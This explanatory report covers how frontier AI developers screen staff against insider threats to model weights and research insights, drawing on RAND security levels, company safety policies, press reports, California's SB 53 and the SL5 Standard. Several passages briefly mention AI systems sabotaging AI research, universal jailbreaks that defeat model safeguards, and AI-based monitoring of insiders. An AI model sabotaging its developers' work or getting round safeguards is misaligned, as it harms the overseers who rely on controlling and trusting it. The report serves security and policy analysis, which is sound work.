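# Personnel screening at frontier AI developers: what companies disclose, what is recommended, and what the law allows

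## What personnel screening is and which AI staff it concerns

Personnel screening, or vetting, means checking a person's identity, record, ties and conduct to decide whether to employ them or trust them with access to something valuable. Governments screen people who handle classified documents, and banks screen people who handle money. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), face a similar problem. Some of their staff can copy a model that was expensive to train, read research that rivals and foreign governments would want, or switch off the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

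An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with authorised access who could misuse it, willingly or not. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI systems, uses the word more narrowly, for someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a wider definition that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". The wider sense is more useful to an employer, who has to make decisions about people before they have done anything.

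### What an insider can reach

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. They are stored in files, which total terabytes for a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why these files matter much more than most company data. To produce the weights afresh, a competitor needs computing hardware, training data and algorithmic improvements. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure into which the numbers fit, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per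 thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief who copies the files can therefore gain most of the value of a training run. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

People who can read, copy or change the weights, or alter the systems that protect them, have privileged access. A developer can keep this group small because most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, as RAND pointed out. Staff can instead use the model through software that answers queries but does not let them copy the files.

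Unpublished research is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the earlier work, covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief a working model at once, a stolen insight lets the thief build better models, possibly for several generations, if the thief has the hardware, data and engineers to exploit it. Some of the most valuable insights are small enough to pass on in a conversation. Source code falls between weights and insights, because it is a file that someone can copy but it also embodies many of the insights. Far more people need it for their daily work than need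 the weights.

Two other assets, the models developers run for their own use and executives' plans, get less attention. RAND lists internal deployment as a separate environment to protect. An internal model may have fewer filters than the version customers get, in which case an employee could misuse it without taking anything out of the building. Executives' plans are mostly shared in conversation. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes a device that an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid in an executive conference room, which could have recorded such conversations.

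Screening therefore concerns more people than the famous researchers. The engineers who run the computing clusters and the security staff who administer permissions may have more control over the weights than a senior scientist does. Screening also concerns contractors and people with no computer account. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed keystroke recorders on its computers.

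### Four kinds of insider

An infiltrator joins a company in order to steal from it. In the method RAND calls "candidate placement", an intelligence service trains someone and helps them become a strong applicant for sensitive jobs. Because many employers select on similar criteria, the service does not have to prepare the agent for one particular company, and it can use people it trained long before that company became a target.

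Other insiders join honestly and are recruited or coerced later. RAND describes subtler methods than a stranger offering cash for secrets, which most employees would refuse and report. Recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, and can tailor the story to the employee's convictions. For example, they might tell an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast about a plan to slow it down. Coercion can start with a request to copy one harmless-looking file as a favour. The employee then learns that this was a serious breach and is threatened with exposure unless they continue. States can also threaten employees' relatives.

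An employee may also act from grievance or for gain without anyone's prompting, for example by taking files to a new employer. This can overlap with recruitment, because a person with something to sell may look for a buyer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders it covers (14.0%), but 238 (21.3%) had colluded with an outsider, so some insiders probably approached the outsider themselves. Only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, though this count misses any signs that went unrecorded. The cases predate the present AI industry, where the proportions could be quite different.

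The last type is the careless employee, who means no harm but misconfigures a server, falls for a fake login page or says too much at a conference. According to RAND, a large portion of insider risk comes from such employees. The 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the highest priority to the risk of secrets getting out through people, whether deliberately or by accident. These are a small panel's opinions rather than a measurement, but the experts in the earlier RAND study, which drew on 32 interviews, also tended to agree that insiders are a significant risk.

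A check at hiring can find only what already exists. An infiltrator already has a hostile intention, and perhaps a false identity, an invented job or a tie to a foreign service. Infiltration is therefore detectable in principle, although a capable service will prefer agents whose papers are genuine. If someone will recruit the employee three years later, the check can find only conditions that would make recruitment easier, such as heavy debts, and most people with heavy debts never betray anyone. Someone who steals for gain may have done it before and left a record. The check cannot find a grievance against the company, because that develops only after the person starts working there. Carelessness might show up in a reference, but training and well-designed systems will do more to prevent it than vetting will.

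This matters because, as Martin and Mercer report, most known human insiders became active after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. The record probably understates the share of infiltrators, because the best ones may never be discovered. Even so, an employer who screens people only before hiring them is concentrating on what looks like the rarer case.

### The steps of a screening decision

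Suppose a developer wants to hire an engineer to make its models run faster. Before looking at any candidate, the company has to define the role's access, including whether the engineer needs the weights themselves or only a test system that runs the model behind an interface. This step probably takes the fewest resources, since nobody has to be vetted for access they do not get.

Next, the company collects information. According to Martin and Mercer, pre-employment checks usually cover identity documents, official criminal records, and education and work history. Employers check education and work history mainly to see whether the application is honest. Some employers also look for serious financial or psychological vulnerabilities and for known associations with hostile actors.

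Then someone must adjudicate, which means deciding under written criteria whether the findings should bar the person from access. If our engineer went bankrupt eight years ago and has a brother who works for a foreign ministry, neither fact shows disloyalty, but reasonable people would weigh them differently. Written criteria specify in advance which facts count, how far time or a good explanation reduces their weight, and who makes the final decision. Without them, two candidates with the same history can get opposite decisions depending on who reads the file. Adjudication can also lead to a partial restriction, such as hiring the engineer but denying her access to the model weights.

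If the answer is favourable, the company grants the access it defined at the start, and ideally no more. Access tends to grow afterwards because people keep their old permissions when they change roles, which security specialists call privilege creep. After a few years, our engineer may be able to reach things she was never assessed for.

The other reason to re-check staff is that people and their circumstances change. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US association that works on intelligence and security policy, argues in *Human Resources and Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020) that when trusted people commit crimes, their behaviour has usually changed first in ways an employer could notice. It concludes that screening at hiring, even with infrequent repeats, is not enough. Employers can re-check staff by reviewing their records again, monitoring computer use automatically,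 or giving colleagues a confidential way to raise concerns.

Finally, the company withdraws access when the person leaves or changes jobs, or when a concern arises. It can do this in stages, as in the conference-room case, where OpenAI first narrowed the employee's access and then suspended it, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Withdrawal cuts the person off from weights fairly completely, unless she has already made a copy, but she keeps the research insights she remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count former employees as a distinct route by which insights leak, and their experts thought even amateur attackers could exploit it.

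### Screening and access controls

Developers use screening to judge people, and access controls to limit what anyone can do, whatever their character. The standard example of an access control is two-person approval, under which no employee can carry out a sensitive action alone. RAND includes it from the third of its five security levels, the lowest meant to withstand insiders. Other controls keep staff from copying the model weights, or limit how fast data can leave the system that holds them.

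The great advantage of such controls is that they do not require employers to judge employees' intentions, which employers do badly. Martin and Mercer say that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk, and that many established personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them. The controls also work against careless employees, and against outsiders who have stolen an honest employee's password, a threat that a background check on that employee would not address.

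Suppose, hypothetically, that one person in a thousand would misuse access to the weights and that 200 people have access. The chance that the group includes at least one such person is about 18%. If copying the weights requires two willing people, the chance that the group includes at least two is below 2%. With only 20 people, these chances fall to about 2% and 0.02%. Reducing the number of people with access, which RAND calls a critical component of dealing with insiders, therefore lowers the risk about as much in this example as requiring a second approver, and doing both lowers it far more than either alone.

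But the calculation assumes that people go wrong independently and that the second approver looks at the request before agreeing to it. The first assumption fails when a recruiter approaches a whole team or when friends share a grievance. In Carnegie Mellon University's cases, 128 insiders (11.5%) had colluded with at least one other insider.

INSA (2021) also observes that trusted insiders can identify physical and network controls and work around them, particularly when legitimate access disguises what they are doing. The people who administer these controls can often weaken them, and no permission system governs what a researcher says outside work. Screening has most to add in these cases because the company is relying on the person. The case for combining screening with controls is therefore stronger than the case for either alone. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security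 research centre, likewise treats pre-employment screening as one practice alongside security awareness, monitoring and active intervention when an employee becomes disgruntled.

### False clearances and false rejections

Screening can produce a false clearance, which gives access to someone who goes on to misuse it, or a false rejection, which denies access to someone who would have been trustworthy. With the same information, a stricter standard reduces false clearances but increases false rejections. Reducing both requires better information or a narrower grant of access.

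Because harmful insiders are rare, false rejections can easily outnumber correct ones. If two of 1,000 applicants would do serious harm, and a check catches one of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the company rejects about 50 people wrongly and one correctly, and still hires the other harmful applicant. These numbers are also invented, and a real check could be better or worse.

False rejections and false clearances harm different people. A false rejection deprives the candidate of a job, and perhaps of a career if other developers apply the same criteria, and it deprives the developer of a researcher it wanted. If the criteria rely heavily on nationality or family abroad, the people wrongly rejected will mostly be those with foreign ties, however loyal they are. A false clearance can lose the developer its secrets and its advantage, but if a stolen model can help with cyberattacks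 or weapons, much of the damage falls on people who had no part in the hiring decision. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore screen less than the public would want.

Inside the company, incentives can instead favor rejecting too many people. A false clearance may lead to an arrest and an inquiry into who approved the person, while a false rejection usually goes unnoticed because the candidate never gets the chance to prove it wrong. An official who expects blame only for false clearances has reason to reject every doubtful case, and the company will find this hard to detect from its own records.

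## What frontier AI developers have disclosed about vetting staff

Outsiders rarely learn whom a developer turned away or why. Employers who want to copy good practice and regulators who doubt a company's claims have to rely on what the company publishes and what its staff tell reporters. For a first judgement, it would be enough to know whether the company runs background checks, for which roles, how deep the checks go, how often it repeats them, and whether they cover contractors.

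Anthropic has written at some length about insiders, but it gives none of these facts in its current safety policy or in the security chapter of its May 2025 report on stronger safeguards. There is still some reason to think it runs checks. Newspapers have reported tighter vetting at OpenAI and Google, but with little detail about what it involves.

### Anthropic

Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing its most serious risks, in September 2023. Earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic intended the third level, ASL-3, mainly for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons capable of mass harm.

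Anthropic (2026) still carries on its policy page the non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that it published in October 2024. They include "multiple clearance levels, data classification, and granular, per-role permission sets", along with a "structured insider threat program to incentivize risk reporting". These clearances are the company's own and are separate from government security clearances. The plans do not specify how a person qualifies for one. A clearance could require a background investigation, or only a manager's confirmation that the job requires the access.

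The same plans give more detail about vetting outsiders than about vetting staff. Anthropic published no criteria for vetting employees, but it wrote that it would put partners who want a model with adjusted safeguards through "enhanced due diligence", with the partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use as criteria. It also said it would buy employees' computers from vetted manufacturers.

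Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025 is more specific about which insiders the safeguards should stop. It defines a "basic" insider as someone with no standing or temporary access to systems that process model weights, and a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has standing access or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill, so a highly skilled programmer without such access counts as basic. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders and placed sophisticated and "state-compromised" insiders outside the scope of ASL-3.

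The report also describes a control on employees who do need access to the weights. Each time, they must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission then expires. Anyone who goes through this procedure is, almost by definition, a sophisticated insider. The control makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them. An employer would most want to screen people with this privileged access.

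Until 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for broadening the exclusion. For weapons, Anthropic argues that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thinks that a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats the safeguards, is more likely to lead to this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, it argues that the main danger is sabotage by the AI system itself, which generally does not require stolen weights.

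The first argument relies too heavily on the small number of potential thieves. Having few of them makes a theft less likely but no less harmful, because a single thief who posted the files online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Outsiders also can't check how small the number is, because Anthropic doesn't give it in the changelog or in the report's security chapter.

Anthropic later gave a different reason for leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's February 2026 risk report as saying that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 Anthropic had argued that the models in question did not need this protection. Both statements can be true, but the later one is more useful for judging the company's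 security. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the next risk report still left sophisticated insiders out of scope and added that no frontier developer currently meets the bar. Anthropic is in a poor position to know this about its competitors, though none of them has an obvious reason to understate its own security.

The current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its strongest language on insiders applies to a future stage, when AI systems could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that all developers at that stage be able to argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that apply to employees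 and contractors, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For that stage, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders".

All of these measures restrict or monitor what people do once they have access, and the policy does not mention background checks. It makes sense for the measures to include the chief executive, since a founder presumably never went through a hiring check. But the policy does not explain how the company decides whom to trust in the first place. It refers to "regular-clearance" staff, who receive risk reports with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised these staff the unredacted reports. It now promises those only to a group of at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of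 some information and the company's growth. Some system of clearances therefore exists, as the 2024 plans foresaw, but the policy does not define it.

The clearest statement about vetting is in the August 2026 risk report, and it is about contractors. According to ai.rud.is, the report covers about 50,000 people who rate or correct model outputs for outside vendors, and only those vendors had vetted them. The report discusses them because they had used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A disclosure that covers only employees can still mislead, because it would leave out these contractors, who had a less restricted model than the public did.

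Anthropic's certifications suggest that it screens employees. The company says it is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and draws on NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. ISO 27001's reference list of controls includes background checks on candidates, in proportion to the risk, although a company can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. NIST 800-53 also includes screening people before they get access and rescreening them later. A certified company therefore probably runs checks, but the certificate isn't evidence that they go beyond a search of criminal records. For its ordinary controls, Anthropic refers readers of the ASL-3 report to a separate website.

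### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

These six companies have also published safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares them with Anthropic's and five others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found commitments on securing model weights in eleven of the twelve policies, including those of all six companies. Personnel screening is not one of the nine common elements it identifies, but a developer could easily treat it as part of weight security. The commitments alone do not show what background checks, if any, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon carry out.

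Most of these policies require stronger security when a model approaches a specified level of dangerous capability. OpenAI, for example, requires "appropriate security controls" while it is developing a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. This works reasonably well for technical controls, which a company can tighten quickly, but less well for vetting, because investigating people takes time and those who already have access will usually keep it in the meantime. A developer that waits for a model to become dangerous before deciding whom to vet will probably complete the vetting too late.

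In a passage of its Preparedness Framework that Delaney and colleagues quote, OpenAI writes that safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 scope because it makes no exception for people with access to the weights. But OpenAI is stating an aim, and Anthropic's narrower statement may be more candid.

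Google has made a more measurable claim. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that Google wrote in its model card for Gemini 2.5, the company's published description of the model, that the model has "been aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 is one step below the first RAND level meant to withstand insiders, so taken at face value, Google was not claiming that it could stop a determined employee. "Aligned with" is also weaker than "meets", and does not imply that anyone outside Google checked.

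A security level covers a set of measures, and a company can exceed it in one area while falling short in another, so the statement does not show that Google does little vetting. It also concerns only one family of models from 2025, so it does not establish how Google protects later ones. Delaney and Acharya say it is impossible to tell exactly which level each company has reached.

### What newspapers have reported

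Press accounts contain details that the companies have not published, but rely heavily on unnamed sources. Only one of the four main accounts is about vetting in the ordinary sense. According to Saxena in Asia Financial, the Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other US technology companies had stepped up vetting of staff and potential hires because of fears about Chinese espionage. Saxena doesn't specify what the companies checked, for which jobs, or how often.

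Strider Technologies sells screening that flags people for further checks. It draws on data about how foreign agencies approach companies, including through Chinese "talent plans" that recruit scientists and engineers with high pay. Saxena does not say that Google or OpenAI bought this service. Some of the pressure to vet staff came from investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital was asking companies it had invested in to step up security screening of their employees.

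City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* (2025) relays a second Financial Times report, from July 2025, that OpenAI uses "information tenting", under which only people formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans and was developing some sensitive projects on offline computers. The system reportedly frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI said that it was not responding to any particular breach and that it was "investing heavily" in security and privacy. Tenting reduces the number of people OpenAI has to trust with any one secret, but the company still has to decide whom to admit, and the account does not cover how it does so.

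In October 2026, after the arrest in the conference-room case, The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's counter-espionage training. In the version Mint republished, trainers told employees about a spy who befriended a colleague at a playground where both had brought a child. They also warned about strangers offering money or romance. Employees learned not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone had compromised the cleaners. The newspaper reported that Anthropic and Google had given similar warnings. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a security team whose experience includes insider risk.

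This training addresses attempts to recruit employees after they are hired, but it depends on employees recognising an approach and reporting it, and the Journal gives no evidence of how often they do. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company selling tools to detect insider risk, told the newspaper that the traditional method of verifying someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with the research on when known insiders turned.

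The most critical account is a November 2026 Reuters story, which NDTV carried. Five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some left meetings with leaders believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. According to these people, OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They added that the repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but that AI agents can now search that much material.

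OpenAI disputed part of this, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". Reuters also reported that an executive had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, which suggests that management thought security still needed considerable work.

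The accounts of tenting in 2025 and open code in 2026 are compatible, because a company can restrict access to a few projects and leave the rest of its code widely readable. How much screening engineers need depends on what the readable code reveals. If it explains how several valuable projects work, as the five sources claim, then nearly every engineer at OpenAI held a position of some trust, and the company would have had to either vet all of them to a fairly high standard or restrict the code. OpenAI's reply implies that it is restricting access.

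### What California requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. Part of the framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for preventing internal or external parties from modifying or transferring unreleased model weights without authorisation. Internal parties include employees and contractors. However, this provision does not cover research insights or specifically require developers to disclose whether they run background checks.

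Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose text is substantially identical, require a company to describe its practices and follow its own plan but set "no minimum standard for this plan". A developer could therefore write that it restricts and monitors access to its weights without mentioning vetting. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further by committing its signatories to protect against insider threats.

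Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic calls the plan its Frontier Compliance Framework. It said in the announcement that the framework covers how the company protects model weights, and that much of it grew out of practices the company had followed for years. METR compared safety policies in the same month, just before the law took effect, so other developers may have added to their texts since.

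SB 53 may even discourage detail, because a developer that breaks the commitments in its framework faces monetary penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. If a company writes that it re-investigates everyone with access to the weights every two years, it breaks a published commitment when it falls behind. Even at a company with an excellent programme, a cautious lawyer would rather write that it "takes appropriate steps to manage insider risk", a commitment it could hardly break.

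The law also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Employee misuse of a powerful internal model seems to be one such risk, so a company could describe its vetting in these summaries without publishing it. But developers have wide discretion over what the summaries contain.

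### Confidentiality and reporting to regulators

Companies have a reasonable argument for saying little. When Anthropic published its 2024 plans, it said it was describing them only at a high level, to balance transparency against protecting sensitive details. Delaney and colleagues, who want more reporting, agree that a public account of insider defences could show a malicious insider how to get around them. An intelligence service that knows a company checks only criminal records can send someone with a clean one. If it knows which jobs come with repeated checks, it can aim for the others. An employee who knows what behaviour triggers a review can avoid that behaviour.

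The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some details than for others. An infiltrator who applies for a job will learn a good deal about the hiring check by going through it, so hiding its existence protects almost nothing. An attacker would also gain little from knowing that every contractor with access to the weights goes through the same check as an employee. The criteria for deciding doubtful cases are more sensitive, and the triggers for monitoring are more sensitive still. Anthropic has disclosed that 5.2% of its employees worked on security and closely related tasks in May 2025, which suggests that companies can release some exact figures without much danger.

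Secrecy also hurts companies that screen well. If no developer publishes anything about its screening, outsiders can't tell careful developers from careless ones, and the careful ones get no credit for the money they spent or the candidates they lost. This is one reason to let someone outside the company see the details, even if the public can't.

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report regularly to regulators on the risks of using their own models internally, with a confidential annex of evidence about insiders' means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of means would show how much more an employee could do with an internal model than with public ones, for example in designing a weapon. Evidence of motive would include a summary of pre-hiring background checks for high-risk roles, any breaches of security rules by employees and contractors, and the company's process for handling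 worrying behaviour, including how many people it flagged. Evidence of opportunity would show who has access to what, including the number of people at each access level and the number who can use models with reduced safety filters.

The paper acknowledges that this proposal goes beyond current industry practice, especially on insiders. The proposal would fill most of the gaps in the public record, because a regulator could compare a company's count of people with access to the model weights against its description of how it vets them. It would also cover contractors, whom the paper includes throughout.

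Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged individuals as favourable evidence on motive, provided that the company's vetting is thorough and its deterrents are strong. But a company that vets less carefully will also flag fewer people, and a written summary may not reveal how careful the vetting was. A regulator would learn more from tests, such as whether the company's screeners notice false entries planted in a sample application. Delaney and colleagues do ask for tests of insider scenarios, but only as evidence on opportunity, and those tests examine technical defences. They also concede that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, particularly from foreign agents, and that the usefulness of reporting depends on the regulator's ability to assess it.

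A private reviewer could do some of the same work. Under its current policy, Anthropic will give outside reviewers a risk report with almost nothing removed, and they will publish their opinion of it, including whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. The policy requires such a review when a report covers models above the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand a review at other times. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, after the August 2026 risk report. The reviewers must be experts in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and may know little about personnel security, so a review of vetting would need someone with that expertise.

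### A checklist for judging a disclosure

The questions below apply to any developer's description of how it protects against insiders. The answers come from the security chapter of Anthropic's ASL-3 report, which is a fair test because Anthropic wrote it to show that it had met its own standard.

| Question | Anthropic, ASL-3 report, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Does the company say that it runs background checks, and for which roles? | No mention. |
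| How deep do the checks go, and who decides doubtful cases? | No mention. |
| How often does the company repeat them? | No mention. Permission to use the weights expires, but that is a limit on access and involves no new look at the person. |
| Do contractors and partners have to meet the same standard? | Partners that host its models must have equivalent security controls, including "insider threat protections". No detail on vetting. |
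| Which insiders does the company claim to withstand? | Only those who neither have access to systems that process the weights nor can request it. |
| Does the measure exist yet? | Two-person approval does. Anthropic calls its limits on outgoing data "preliminary". |
| Has anyone outside the company checked? | Outside auditors have examined its security, and it holds several certifications. No findings on staff vetting. |

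The fifth question matters most because its answer can change what the other answers mean. A company could describe extensive checks on its whole workforce and still, in a footnote, claim no protection against the people who can access the weights. Anthropic did publish the definition, so a careful reader can work out who falls outside it.

A better disclosure could be quite short. A developer might write that everyone, including contractors, must pass identity, employment and criminal-record checks before they can request access to the weights, and again every three years. It would also name the firm that confirmed this and the month it did so. An attacker would learn little that a job applicant would not, and a regulator could check whether the statement was true.

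## Deciding whom to screen and how deeply under the proposed security levels

A developer has to decide which of its staff need which checks. Investigating everyone as thoroughly as an intelligence agency would is slow and intrusive, but running only a criminal-record search leaves the people who can copy the model weights almost unexamined. Two published scales address this choice in some detail. RAND's scale starts from the attacker a company wants to withstand. The SL5 Standard, which a task force wrote to detail RAND's highest level, starts from what each employee can access.

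### RAND's levels for model weights

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, and a system reaches the level if it can probably stop that class. The standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks by its class of attacker. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND thinks such a system would need. An organisation must also meet the requirements of all lower levels. The table lists the measures that most directly concern people, in close to RAND's own wording.

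| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Periodic mandatory training; monitoring software for network access; drills to identify and educate employees who break the rules |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An insider threat program; a program for reporting security risks; making employees aware that the company monitors their use of the weights |
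| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations | An advanced insider threat program; occasional integrity testing of employees; vetting of investors and others in positions of influence |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Supervised physical access for everyone; personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI |

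The first two levels, SL1 and SL2, are about training and discipline. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer that aims only for SL2 therefore gets little guidance on whom to vet.

RAND first addresses insiders at SL3, where it recommends an insider threat program. That term could cover anything from a confidential reporting line to a team of investigators, so it does not specify how deep a background check should go. But RAND also asks organisations at this level to implement NIST SP 800-171, the US government's security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information. These requirements include screening people before they get access. RAND also considers it critical at this level to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and to harden the software through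 which the remaining people use them.

At SL4 the measures begin to resemble those around a security clearance. They include integrity testing, which usually means staging a situation, such as an improper request, to see how an employee responds. Vetting extends to investors because an investor can press a company into a partnership that gives an outsider legitimate access to its systems, possibly without the company realising it. At SL5 the comparison is explicitly with Top Secret/SCI, a category of US intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance may see only with further approval. That approval requires a government background investigation, and a company could hardly offer equivalent protection without investigating its own people to a similar depth.

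RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It compiled them by consulting experts repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether a company that follows the SL4 list can withstand SL4 attackers. The experts agreed fairly closely about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about basic questions at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also agreed more on which measures belonged in each list than on which ones contribute most to security. The benchmarks therefore don't settle how much a developer should spend on vetting rather than on, say, two-person approval.

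The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The number affects how deeply a company can screen, because it can investigate 30 people far more thoroughly than 300.

Companies seem to have been well short of the upper levels when these proposals appeared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserts that no company was then meeting SL3, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Both statements are too old to show where any particular company stands now.

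### The SL5 Standard's tiers of staff

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data-centre companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's first draft of the standard, version 0.1, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but note that being thanked does not imply endorsing everything in the document. They assume a developer close to fully automating AI research, and an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state.

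The standard would have a developer assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level would depend on the position's access to "covered models", those the developer has decided need SL5 protection, and to the infrastructure that secures them. The developer would review the levels once a year and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly. Because the level belongs to the position, an engineer who moves to a more sensitive job would have to go through the check for that job. This partly addresses the problem of access growing unnoticed.

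SenL-1 covers staff with baseline corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights, who work in compartments so that each can reach only some of the protected systems. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact membership of the tiers in between to a separate document, but the duties they attach to each tier roughly indicate how sensitive the jobs are.

| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
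|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Heavier than at SenL-2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Heavier than at SenL-3 | Notifying the company of travel; acknowledging two-person authorisation |
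| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", named after the long questionnaire that the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. It would ask for a similarly comprehensive account of the person's background, and the company would consult whatever private sources the law allows. Interviews at the two highest tiers are meant to assess character and reliability, which are hard to judge from records.

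The standard's requirements for the lowest tier are surprisingly demanding. Someone in sales with no way to reach the model weights would have to fill in a form modelled on the one used for security clearances, then repeat the process a year and a half later. The longest and shortest intervals between checks differ by only five months, so the tiers differ much more in the depth of the check than in its frequency. A company could reasonably object that this spends effort on people who can do little harm. The best reply is probably that an infiltrator may take a junior job first and apply for a sensitive one later, and the company would then already have several years of answers to compare. The later section on continuous evaluation covers whether repeated checks find enough to justify their cost.

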